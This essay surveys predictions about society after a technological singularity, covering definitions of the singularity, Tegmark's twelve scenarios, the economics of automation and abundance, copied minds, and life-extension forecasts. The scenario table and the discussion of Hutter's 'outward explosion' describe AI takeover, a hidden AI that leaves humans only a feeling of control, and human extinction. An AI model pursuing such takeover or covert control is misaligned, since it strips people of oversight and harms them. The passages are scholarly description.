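# Society after a singularity: abundance, stagnation, religious revival and a return to pre-industrial life

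## The singularity and the futures predicted after it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive technical change, making forecasts based on human history unreliable. Most writers expect the first such intelligence to be a machine. Some expect it to come from improved human brains, or from people closely connected to computers. A mind that exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task is usually called a superintelligence.

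Predictions about the society that would follow a singularity vary widely. In some, people die out. In others, they live for centuries in plenty, lose interest in further progress, turn against science, go back to church, or give up machinery altogether. Predictions of extinction and machine rule are mostly claims about machines. History, economics and the sociology of religion can help assess the predictions in which people survive and keep some say over how they live, because these depend on how people behave.

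### Five meanings of one word

The word "singularity" came into this debate from the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute to him, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how fast technology and human life were changing. The change seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes the passage and remarks that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of normal progress, not superhuman minds.

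The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for the singularity in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

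Vinge's idea of the singularity centers on the creation of a superhuman mind, which could come from a computer, a network that "wakes up", an interface so intimate that its user counts as superhuman, or biology. Vinge argues by analogy with animals, which adapt about as fast as natural selection works. Humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads. Minds that did this faster still would be roughly as far ahead of us as we are of the animals. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates Vinge's first attempt at the idea in print to *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Ten years later, Vinge wrote that it would be surprising if such a mind appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

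In *Reinventing humanity*, Ray Kurzweil describes the singularity as a period rather than an event, in which technology changes so fast that it alters human existence irreversibly and people combine their own brain power with that of their computers. On this view, nobody need be left behind, because people themselves accelerate. The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity is Near* adds that growth stays finite throughout, and would look like a break in history only to humans who had declined the enhancements.

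Machine intelligence hardly matters in the singularity that the physicist Alexander Panov describes in *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*. Panov lists 19 revolutions in the history of life, among them the Cambrian explosion, the invention of farming and the arrival of computers around 1950. Each resolved a crisis, and the phases between them shorten by a constant ratio. Extended forward, the series converges on 2004, give or take 15 years, a point Panov calls "a crisis of crises".

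If one phase lasts *T* years and each later phase is shorter than the one before by a factor *r* greater than 1, infinitely many phases take a finite total of *T* + *T*/*r* + *T*/*r*² + … = *Tr*/(*r* − 1) years. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, sets out a well-known argument about computers that uses the same sum. In this argument, computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once machines do the research, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on. With *T* = 2 and *r* = 2, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

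Neither Hutter nor Panov expects a literal infinity. Hutter reserves the word singularity for infinite change in finite time and thinks the laws of physics probably forbid it. Panov calls the point of convergence a mathematical artefact, and takes it as a sign that a pattern some four billion years old must give way to another. Nineteen events, which somebody had to select, are weak evidence even for that conclusion, and Hutter gives a similar warning about data selection in Kurzweil's graphs. The latest date in Panov's range, 2019, has also passed. Panov does allow the singularity to spread over the first half of the century, so the missed date doesn't refute the claim, but the wider range makes it harder to test.

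An imaginary case shows how the five meanings differ. A laboratory builds a machine that out-thinks every living scientist, but the machine cannot design a better one, and nobody joins a brain to it. By Vinge's definition the singularity has arrived, since a superhuman mind now drives research. Good's ultraintelligent machine exists, but the explosion has not happened. Kurzweil's merger has not begun. By Panov's definition, the answer would depend on whether civilisation had got past its wars and shortages. By von Neumann's, it would depend on whether ordinary human affairs carried on, which would not yet be known.

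In late 2026, machines do expert work in several fields. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's most difficult simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run, though the network had no active defenders. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) described how, earlier that month, Anthropic's model Claude settled a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces with a counterexample that computer proof checkers accepted. Good's argument depends most on machines improving machines. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under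 1% in February. People still supervise that work, but their part in it is shrinking quickly.

### Whether anything can be foreseen

Vinge's objection to predicting what happens after the singularity is that you would need to be at least as clever as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI, gives the example of chess, where you must play as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move. Vinge described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future". In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still held that events past the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm", and concluded that long-term planning is impractical in any future that contains one.

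If nothing can be known about life after the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, neither optimistic nor pessimistic forecasts of it are justified. Yudkowsky points out that the common habit of extending today's trends past that point to describe life in 2099 contradicts this claim. It also contradicts the theory of an intelligence explosion, under which the pace of change would jump.

Vinge did not always make so strong a claim. In 1998 several critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, complained that the word "unknowable" stopped people thinking. Vinge replied with a milder claim, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past, and denied that anything would become infinite. He admitted that the stronger version was still an intuition and that he had no decisive argument for it. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found little to object to in the milder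 version.

The chess example supports the opposing view. A weak player cannot predict Deep Blue's next move, but can confidently predict that Deep Blue will win and that its bishops will stay on their own colours. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) argues more generally that predictability comes in degrees, and ruling out even one scenario is a degree of it. Predictability also does not always decrease further into the future. For example, it may be hard to guess where a traveller will be one hour into a journey, but clear where they will be after five.

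Physics limits the possible futures, much as the rules of chess limit a game. The Earth has a fixed surface and receives a fixed amount of sunlight, and no intelligence can send a signal faster than light. Selection is another constraint. Panov suggests that especially aggressive bands of early humans, once they had stone tools, may have left no descendants. By the same reasoning, he argues, a civilisation that survives its worst crises must have found some way to restrain violence and consumption, because those that did not are gone. This reasoning applies only to survivors, so it gives no assurance that we will be among them.

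Human nature is the constraint that matters most for predictions about society. Unaltered people will still want company, status and the welfare of their children, whatever the machines do. They may even live somewhat apart from the machines. Hutter distinguishes an outward explosion, in which computers take over more and more matter and humans in the way must flee or perish, from an inward one, in which a fixed amount of matter turns into ever better computers. Humans outside an inward explosion would soon understand nothing of what happened inside it. They would watch it as if it were a black hole at a safe distance, and get on with their own lives. Vinge mentions a similar scenario by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which old-style humans keep the Earth and competition is fierce everywhere else.

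So we might be able to forecast human society even if we can't understand the inner life of the machines beside it. But this reply works only for people who stay roughly as they are. If people merge with machines, as Kurzweil predicts, or let machines rework their desires, evidence about past and present humans becomes much less useful, and Vinge's objection regains nearly its full force.

### Twelve scenarios and four

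The best-known list of outcomes is in physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Ariel Conn's *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (2017) summarises the book's twelve scenarios for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The table sorts them by whether they come after superintelligence, come about instead of it, or are ways of preventing it, a distinction that predictions of this kind tend to blur. "Uploads" are human minds copied into software.

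| Scenario | What happens | Relation to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist under property rights | After |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | After |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence interferes as little as it can while preventing a second one; progress stalls for good | After |
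| Protector god | A hidden, nearly all-powerful AI raises human happiness and leaves people feeling in control | After |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use the wealth it makes, for good or ill | After |
| Conquerors | AI takes control and gets rid of humanity | After |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who regard them as worthy children | After |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who lament their fate | After |
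| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads coexist without property, on a guaranteed income | Instead |
| Self-destruction | Humanity dies out first by other means, such as nuclear war or engineered disease | Instead |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research | Prevention |
| Reversion | Society returns to pre-technological life in the style of the Amish, a Christian group that restricts modern technology | Prevention |

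Whether the egalitarian utopia follows a singularity depends on whether speed alone is enough for one. Conn's summary of this future includes no superintelligence, but it does include uploads, and an upload running a million times faster than a brain would be what Vinge calls "weak superhumanity".

Of the eight scenarios that follow superintelligence, three leave humans dead, replaced or caged. In the other five, people carry on, but how much control they have varies widely. Under the protector god, they may have little more than a feeling of control. The gatekeeper scenario is the exception because technical progress stops after superintelligence arrives, the reverse of what Good and Vinge expected.

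Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, presents the twelve futures as options to choose from, not as a forecast, and urges readers to ask what they want to happen instead of what will happen. Members of the public said which futures they preferred and answered questions about whether superintelligence is desirable at all, who should control it, and whether an AI helper ought to be conscious. The page gives the responses of the first 14,866 people to take part. They chose to answer a questionnaire attached to a book about AI, so their preferences cannot be taken to represent those of people in general, and preferences are weak evidence about what will happen.

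The physicist and novelist David Brin has a shorter list. In *David Brin's speculations about the future*, he directs readers to the essay *Singularities and Nightmares*, which allows for four outcomes: self-destruction, a positive singularity, a negative singularity, and retreat. An earlier version, which Vinge quotes in the 1998 replies, had only three because it did not divide the singularity into positive and negative. It described retreat as a return to a more traditional society that discourages the sort of exploration that might lead to either of the other two outcomes. Brin's retreat, like Tegmark's reversion, is therefore a way of preventing a singularity, and only the positive and negative singularities describe what might follow one.

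Vinge doubts that the singularity can be prevented. He argues that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military and even artistic advantage that a government that forbids it only ensures that someone else makes it first. Hutter agrees that resisting a technology with markets behind it is very hard, citing the slow progress of climate talks, but does not call it impossible. The argument is strongest where rivals exist and can hide what they are doing. It applies much less to a world with one government or one gatekeeper.

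Vinge takes more seriously the possibility that the singularity never arrives. In the 2007 talk, he imagines that programmers never learn to exploit their hardware, ever larger software projects collapse, and people come to speak of an "Age of Failed Dreams". He describes three long-run paths from there. The first is a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. The second is a peaceful golden age with a smaller population and a high standard of living for everyone, close to the end of progress that the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted. The third, which Vinge finds more plausible than the golden age, is a cycle of disasters and recoveries. Bostrom's categories of extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity cover largely the same futures.

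Two of the most quoted pictures of a quiet future, reversion to pre-industrial life and Vinge's golden age, are therefore not strictly predictions about life after a singularity. Reversion prevents superintelligence, and the golden age happens instead of it. Vinge noted that Stent himself said the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to break the golden-age projection. Placing either picture after the singularity requires a further assumption. A society that returns to pre-industrial life after building a superintelligence must first have dealt with the superintelligence or have its consent.

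### Three ways for progress to stop

Predictions of stagnation conflate three causes. Loss of interest means that people no longer want further progress, although they could have it. Exhaustion means that further discoveries are impossible or cost more than society will pay. Backlash is organised hostility to science or technology that leads to bans, defunding or destruction. For example, a large telescope might go unbuilt because astronomers have lost interest, because the next discovery would need a mirror that is too expensive, or because protesters have blocked the road to the site. A cheaper mirror would help only in the second case.

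Hutter reports that the philosopher David Chalmers drew a similar distinction among the obstacles that could prevent a singularity. Diminishing returns correspond to exhaustion, disinclination to loss of interest, and active prevention to backlash, but a government might also prevent research without any hostility to science. Both Chalmers and Hutter think disinclination is the most likely obstacle, though not a very likely one. These causes can also reinforce one another, as in the decline of science that Panov foresees, where rising costs, fading public interest and ethical objections all play a part.

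Exhaustion should show up as a rise in the money and researchers needed for each discovery. Backlash leaves evidence in laws, court cases and sometimes wreckage. Loss of interest is the hardest to document because the only evidence is what people did not bother to do, and a historian can easily mistake it for exhaustion or backlash.

Superintelligence would also affect each of these possible causes of stagnation differently. It might relieve exhaustion, at least where discoveries have become costly or difficult but have not run out. It could well provoke a backlash. Until now, science would have stopped if people lost interest in it, because nobody else could do it, but machines that do research could continue without human interest. Human boredom would end progress after a singularity only if the machines took their instructions from bored humans or lost interest too.

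## Lasting material abundance

Abundance is a state in which everyone can have a high material standard of living without having to work for it. The usual case for expecting it after a singularity has four premises:

1. Machines can do the work that people now do.
2. Output then grows with machines and energy instead of with the number of workers.
3. The gains reach everyone.
4. Population growth does not absorb them.

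Any of these conditions can fail while the others are met. An economy could grow enormously and leave most people with nothing, or it could share its output fairly among so many people that each gets very little.

### Machines in place of workers

The economist Pascual Restrepo formalises the claim about labour in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). In his model, the amount of any kind of work done is *X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*, where *L* is human labour, *Q* is computing power, and *α* is the computing power needed to match one unit of human labour. If no machine can do a task, *α* is infinite. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the know-how that makes *α* finite for every task. For some tasks, *α* may still be so high that it makes more sense to leave them to people.

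*α* might stay infinite for physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people do easily, such as folding laundry, are often hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that a single essential physical task that machines couldn't do would keep human labour in the economy, however much computing power there was. *α* might also stay infinite for care, but Restrepo doubts that many people would insist on a human if a system matched the best therapists in the world, knew its patients perfectly and never got tired.

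Some people would surely still prefer human work, but a few holdouts don't matter much. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel point out that full automation, in the sense that matters for growth, requires a machine-made alternative close enough that buyers don't shift their spending to the human version as the machine version gets cheap. Machines don't have to take every job, so violinists could go on giving concerts.

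The objection that people must supervise AI is harder to dismiss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that if AI agents multiply faster than people can check their work, much of what they produce will look useful but do hidden damage. Human checking would then limit useful output even where machines could do everything else. This limit would last only until people could trust machines to check other machines.

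### Growth, and the tasks that hold it back

Until now, machines have needed workers. A worker gains little from a third hammer, so adding hammers without adding people soon does little to raise output. Trammell and Patel argue that this limit has kept growth steady for centuries. Once robots can use the hammers and build more robots, each additional machine remains as useful as the last, and the economy can grow by copying its own equipment.

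*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, estimates how fast robots could pay for themselves and automated factories could multiply. A robot that works around the clock puts in about five times a human worker's hours, so in a job that pays $50,000 a year it might earn its owner $250,000. After $25,000 a year for power and wear, it would pay back a purchase price of about $100,000 in under six months. Factories would take longer to copy themselves. If they can do so in two years, and three-quarters of them do nothing else, the number of factories grows by 75% every two years, or about 32% a year.

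The main objection is that output depends on many tasks at once. A builder may have free designs and free concrete, but the number of finished houses still depends on how many an electrician can wire. Economists call such tasks weak links. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changed. Output would rise by a factor of

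(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)),

where *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The table applies the formula to three cases.

| Share of the economy that machines do infinitely well | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2%) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all labour (about 33%) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
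| Nearly everything (95%) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in 95% of the economy would less than quadruple output, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%. If machines take over every task, however, growth explodes. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which surveys this literature, calls forecasts of output after AGI "radically assumption-sensitive".

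Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades. If automation continues at the pace of American business since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than on the old trend. If the whole economy starts to improve as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and explodes around 2060. Both simulations use a rough measure of past automation, which the economists call "heroic" and got by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over. The blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of the reasoning in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), but expects automation to come sooner than they allow and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in the fastest case they consider.

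Past growth in computing power gives reason for caution. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Over that time, the US economy still grew at about 2% a year. But those computers could not do most of what their users did, and AGI would change that, so this record is better evidence about partial automation than about full automation.

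US productivity growth has not yet accelerated. It is still roughly 2% a year, about where Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation begins and well below the 4.2% where the fast one begins. This doesn't rule out a later acceleration, because firms often spend heavily on reorganising around a new technology before any gain appears in the statistics. In the slow simulation, a future with full automation and one with permanent weak links look the same for 75 years. The fast simulation is much easier to test, since growth should be above 6% within four years.

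Restrepo's model does not produce infinite growth even with no weak links left. Output grows 1 + 1/*β* times as fast as computing power, where *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With the estimate of 3.1 for *β* that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, sustaining output growth of 30% a year would require computing power to grow by about 23% a year, which makes energy and materials the next constraint.

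### What stays scarce

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that people produce energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and that covering less than 2% of the oceans with solar panels could raise the total a hundredfold. Building that many of today's panels would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, roughly three times all known and suspected deposits, so miners would have to work much poorer rock or engineers would have to find a substitute. Solar farms in space could raise energy use more than a billionfold.

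Fast growth would use up even these amounts quickly. If energy use rises in step with output at 30% a year, then after 18 years it will be a hundred times today's level, after 35 it will equal all the sunlight that falls on Earth, and after 79 it will be a billion times today's level. Fusion doesn't remove the limit on energy use on Earth, because the energy ends up as heat. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the Earth receives from the sun would warm the planet by about 25°C.

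O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, doubt that output would grow much faster than energy use. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, which rejects growth as a goal for rich countries. When a factory becomes more efficient, they argue, its owners tend to produce more instead of saving the energy. They also hold that once people's needs are met, extra income adds little to wellbeing. If so, abundance requires far less output than is projected in scenarios of explosive growth, and the distribution of that output matters more.

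Land and other natural resources now earn about 5% of world income, according to Trammell and Patel. They expect that share to stay low for a long time and to rise towards 100% only when solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Until then, a shortage of land need not stop anyone from living well. They note that the median American house price, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

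A house on the most beautiful beach in the world is a positional good, meaning that its value lies in being better than what others have. Suppose two families bid for it and one is 20% richer. If both incomes grow a thousandfold, the same family gets the house at a thousand times the price. Growth can improve every other house on the coast, but it can't give both families the best one. Rank, fame and the top job are also positional goods.

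Political and military power is also positional, which weakens one hopeful argument for sharing. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that when the total gain is vast, rivals have less reason to fight for a larger fraction of it. This is persuasive for food and medicine, but much less so for a government that wants to be stronger than its neighbour, because a thousandfold increase in both arsenals leaves their relative strength unchanged.

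### Who gets the income

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technical progress to more than double average incomes on its own. Robot labour could add far more, with perhaps thousands of AI and robot assistants for each person. They call the good outcome "radical shared abundance" but say it isn't guaranteed, because the wealth could end up with a few people.

Most people now live on wages. In Restrepo's model, people can still earn wages after AGI, but no more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work. Wages level off while output keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Computing power might eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁸, so all the brains now alive would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

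Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would earn their old wages. A competitive economy must therefore offer workers as a group at least as much to stay. The proof covers only the total, so individual workers could still lose badly. It also assumes that nothing except labour and computing power is scarce. If land is scarce, the people in the zone would have to outbid data centres for it. Restrepo answers that wages and rents together would still rise, but workers who rent could still be worse off.

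Labour's share of income has been falling in the United States. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of income in private business at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share in the whole economy is lower and has changed less. This decline in labour's share fits Restrepo's prediction, but it may have other causes, and workers in private business still get well over half of the income.

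If wages matter less, ownership matters more, and ownership is very unequal. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of American households hold 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorest half hold 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth. The poorer half mostly own housing, which contributes nothing to making robots. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to widen without limit, because those who save most would keep pulling ahead. In the past, heavy saving by the rich made machines plentiful and workers scarce, which limited the gap by raising wages, but this would no longer happen under full automation.

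Even a tiny share of a much larger output could make people rich. If output rose 2,600 times and all income were divided according to today's pattern of share ownership, the poorest half of Americans would get 1% of the new total, or 26 times everything the country produces now. Since they get at most half of current output, they would be at least 52 times as rich on average. Even if their share then fell to 0.1%, they would be at least five times as rich as today. But people who own nothing would get none of this income, so their abundance would depend entirely on gifts or public payments.

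The blogger Scott Alexander thinks gifts from the rich would be enough to keep everyone well off. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he mocks well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear falling into a "permanent underclass". He argues that nearly all futures bring either annihilation or plenty for everyone, with a "tiny shoreline" between them in which oligarchs own everything. Even then, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's pledge to give away 10% of his wealth might provide a moon for each person. Alexander says the worriers are really afraid that someone else will have "a moon 20% bigger", which is a complaint only about their relative position.

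Part of this is convincing, since one donor with a galaxy to spare would be enough. But a standard of living that depends on a donor's promise is insecure, as readers of Astral Codex Ten objected. One pointed out that workers today can refuse a bad offer. With no labour to withhold, people would depend on politics and law alone for their incomes, and a government could halve the payments to anyone whose opinions it disliked. Another reader defended Alexander, arguing that if the present political order survives, voters can vote themselves an income, and if it doesn't, there is no reason to expect the oligarchs' property rights to survive either.

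That dilemma assumes that votes still have power once voters are no longer needed. Trammell and Patel think they could, since ordinary people might still be able to do enough damage to demand a say. A commenter on their essay replied that engineered diseases threaten people more than they threaten states, and threaten a state less as machines take over its work. The commenter added that human control of the state also depends on elections, the possibility of revolt, and officials and soldiers being human, and that all of these would weaken at about the same time as labour's share of income fell.

 

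Trammell and Patel propose a steep tax on large holdings of capital, which would have to apply almost everywhere because robot factories that need no local workers can go wherever taxes are lowest. Fast growth speeds up the move. At a 5% return, an investor who sends all new investment abroad takes about a decade to have twice as much capital there as at home, compared with less than a year at a 100% return. Poor countries face a further problem because they have caught up in the past by combining cheap labour with imported machines. CIGI's *The Abundance Paradox* warns that they could come to depend on foreign AGI providers.

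This whole debate assumes that people still own the machines. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi lists this among the unstated assumptions of Trammell and Patel's essay, along with the idea that property claims will hold at any scale, up to whole galaxies.

### Copied minds and subsistence

Population growth can use up any fixed gain in wealth. Robin Hanson argues that this would happen very quickly if the first machines able to replace workers were copies of human brains running on computers. A copied mind could start work as soon as someone paid for its hardware, power and cooling, and making more copies would be profitable as long as each earned more than those cost. Each copy would add to the supply of labour and push wages down, until they only just covered the cost of running a mind.

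In Hanson's scenario, the economy would double every month or so, mostly because the number of minds would. The typical copied mind would feel no hunger or pain and would enjoy splendid virtual surroundings, but it would work for at least half its waking hours and earn barely enough to exist. Ordinary humans would live comfortably on their investments, far from the crowded computer cities. Whether this is abundance for everyone depends on whether the copies are counted.

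Hanson's argument for a return to subsistence depends on the workers being people with living costs. If the machines that do the work have no claim on what they make, even a trillion of them are only equipment. The argument also assumes no legal limits on copying workers. Hanson accepts that strong regulation could prevent a return to subsistence, but it would have to apply everywhere, since any place that allowed unlimited copying would soon outgrow the rest.

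Biological populations grow far more slowly, and birth rates in rich countries are low. Hanson thinks these low birth rates are a temporary effect of rapid change, and that selection among groups would eventually reverse them.

### Keeping abundance once it arrives

If output grows by 30% a year for 30 years and then stops growing, it ends up about 2,600 times as large (1.3³⁰). If population stays constant during those 30 years, average income rises by the same factor. If population then grows by 3% a year, average income falls back to its original level in about 266 years, when there are more than 20 trillion people. At 1% a year, the fall takes about 790 years. If the population consists of minds that double in number every month, it takes a little over 11 months.

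One great burst of production can bring abundance, but it will last only if population growth eventually stops, or at least never outpaces growth in output for long. Otherwise, further growth in output only postpones scarcity, because a fast-growing economy would soon use up even the energy from solar farms in space.

Equal sharing makes it harder to limit population growth. Trammell and Patel observe that when ownership is very unequal, large families fall behind because they split their capital among more heirs. If governments cap inequality, that penalty disappears, and the descendants of those with the most children could come to dominate. A payment to every person, including every newborn or new copy, would remove the main economic limit on population growth. A society that wants to keep both the payment and its value would need some rule about who may create new claimants, and that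 rule would likely be bitterly contested.

Handing out shares in the robot economy once would not be enough either. Some people would spend theirs, gamble them away or lose them to fraud, and wages would be too low for them to earn the shares back. Trammell and Patel suggest that the state might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital. A regular income that recipients cannot sell would serve the same purpose, but they would then depend on the government that pays it. If there is a 1% chance each year that a government cancels the payments for good, they have about a 7% chance of lasting the 266 years in the example.

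## Much longer lives

Forecasts of plenty after a singularity often include very long lives, which can mean three things. More people could reach old age because fewer die young. Ageing could slow, so people of 90 are as healthy as people of 60 are now. Or ageing could stop, so the risk of death no longer rises with age.

A society can greatly raise its life expectancy without slowing ageing. Suppose 40% of people die at the age of one and the rest at 66, which gives an average of 40. If the infant deaths stop, the average rises to 66, but adults live no longer than before. In *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024), William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing, notes that average life expectancy in long-lived countries rose between 1990 and 2019 while maximum lifespan did not change.

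Curing the diseases of old age one by one adds little to life expectancy. At the ages when most people die, the risk of death rises by about 10% a year. If medicine halved the risk at every age, a person of 80 would face today's risk for a person of 73, a gain of only about seven years. A cure for a disease that causes a fifth of deaths at every age would add a little over two years. People who survive one disease soon get another, which the public-health professor S. Jay Olshansky compares to a game of Whac-a-Mole in Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*.

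Slowing ageing would delay many of these diseases at once. *Tragedy and delight* points out that this would greatly reduce illness at any given age and also lengthen life, perhaps eventually to 150 years. Many people who want less illness find the longer lifespan unnerving, but they could not have one without the other.

Biologists have already lengthened the lives of animals. According to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five*, silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. Other methods that have worked in animals include clearing out worn-out cells that cause inflammation and resetting old cells with the technology used in cloning. The benefit for humans may be much smaller. In *Escape Velocity*, the life-extension researcher Aubrey de Grey (2004) argues that drugs that imitate a low-calorie diet would add about the same number of years in long-lived species as in short-lived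 ones, a small fraction of a human life. De Grey puts more hope in repairing the damage that builds up with age, which he divides into seven kinds. Good enough repair, repeated often enough, would stop ageing instead of slowing it.

### Escape velocity

Longevity escape velocity means that medicine adds more than one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year, so people can expect to have more years left on each birthday than on the last. De Grey calculates that, because the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age, death rates at every age would have to fall by nearly as much each year to keep a person's risk constant. For example, a 70-year-old with a 2% risk of dying this year would face a 2.2% risk at 71 if medicine did not improve. If the risk at 71 fell by 9.1% in the meantime, it would be 2% again.

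The table shows how long half of a group of such 70-year-olds would survive if death rates kept falling at various speeds.

| Yearly fall in death rates at every age | Half the group dies within about |
|---|---|
| None | 15 years |
| 2% | 17 years |
| 5% | 21 years |
| 9.1% | 35 years |
| 12% | Never |

At 12%, the risk shrinks so quickly that more than half the group would never die. In reality the risk would level off, because people would still die in car crashes and murders even if medicine abolished ageing. If it levelled off at 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly what people in their thirties face in rich countries now, the chance of surviving another *n* years would be 0.999ⁿ. People would live another 1,000 years on average (1/0.001), and half would die within about 693 years. About 37% would live another 1,000 years, but fewer than 1% would live another 5,000.

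De Grey thinks the first treatments need not be very good. If they add 30% to healthy life, their first users gain about 20 years in which researchers can develop something better. People who are slightly too old when the treatments arrive will become frail before the next ones are ready. De Grey concludes that if death rates fell by 10% a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. The weak point is the assumption that death rates would keep falling indefinitely. Each new round of treatment would have to deal with damage that no doctor had ever seen, because nobody would have been that old before.

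A population can stop growing even if people live for centuries, so population growth need not use up abundance. In a stable population, the number of people equals yearly births multiplied by life expectancy. If yearly births stayed constant and life expectancy rose from 80 to 1,000 years, the population would grow to 12.5 times its original size over many centuries and then stop growing. It would grow without limit only if yearly births kept rising.

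### Forecasts and death rates

Ray Kurzweil expects escape velocity in the early 2030s. In 2024 he estimated that medical progress already gives back about four months for every year a person lives, according to TIME's *Ray Kurzweil*. In his book that year, he put escape velocity at 2030 and suggested that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024). MIT News reported that in 2025 he told an audience "roughly 2032", and at 78 he gave Ynetnews about the same date. De Grey was more cautious in 2004, writing that effective treatments were probably at least 25 years away and could take 100.

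Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicts that human lifespans will double. In a 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*, he wrote that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so a further doubling to 150 would be "on trend". PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reports his argument at Davos in January 2025 that the doubling might come in five to ten years, if AI can fit a century of progress in biology into that time and a century of progress would double lifespans.

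The second premise is weaker, because much of the earlier gain in life expectancy came from preventing deaths among the young. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) breaks down the gain in Switzerland, where life expectancy rose by an average of 0.52 years with each birth year between the generations born in 1900 and 1938. Fewer deaths before age 20 account for 0.30 of those years, and fewer deaths after 60 for only 0.11. Rich countries cannot repeat the gain from the young, because very few children there now die.

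Olshansky and colleagues (2024) studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight longest-lived countries. Gains in life expectancy slowed nearly everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. Even in Hong Kong, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 can expect to reach 100. Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed with major gains implausible* (2024) reports the researchers' view that, unless drugs slow ageing, having 15% of women and 5% of men reach 100 would be an optimistic ceiling for most countries this century. The researchers also calculated that if lifespans had kept rising at the old pace, about one in five Japanese women would live past 120 and 6% would reach 150.

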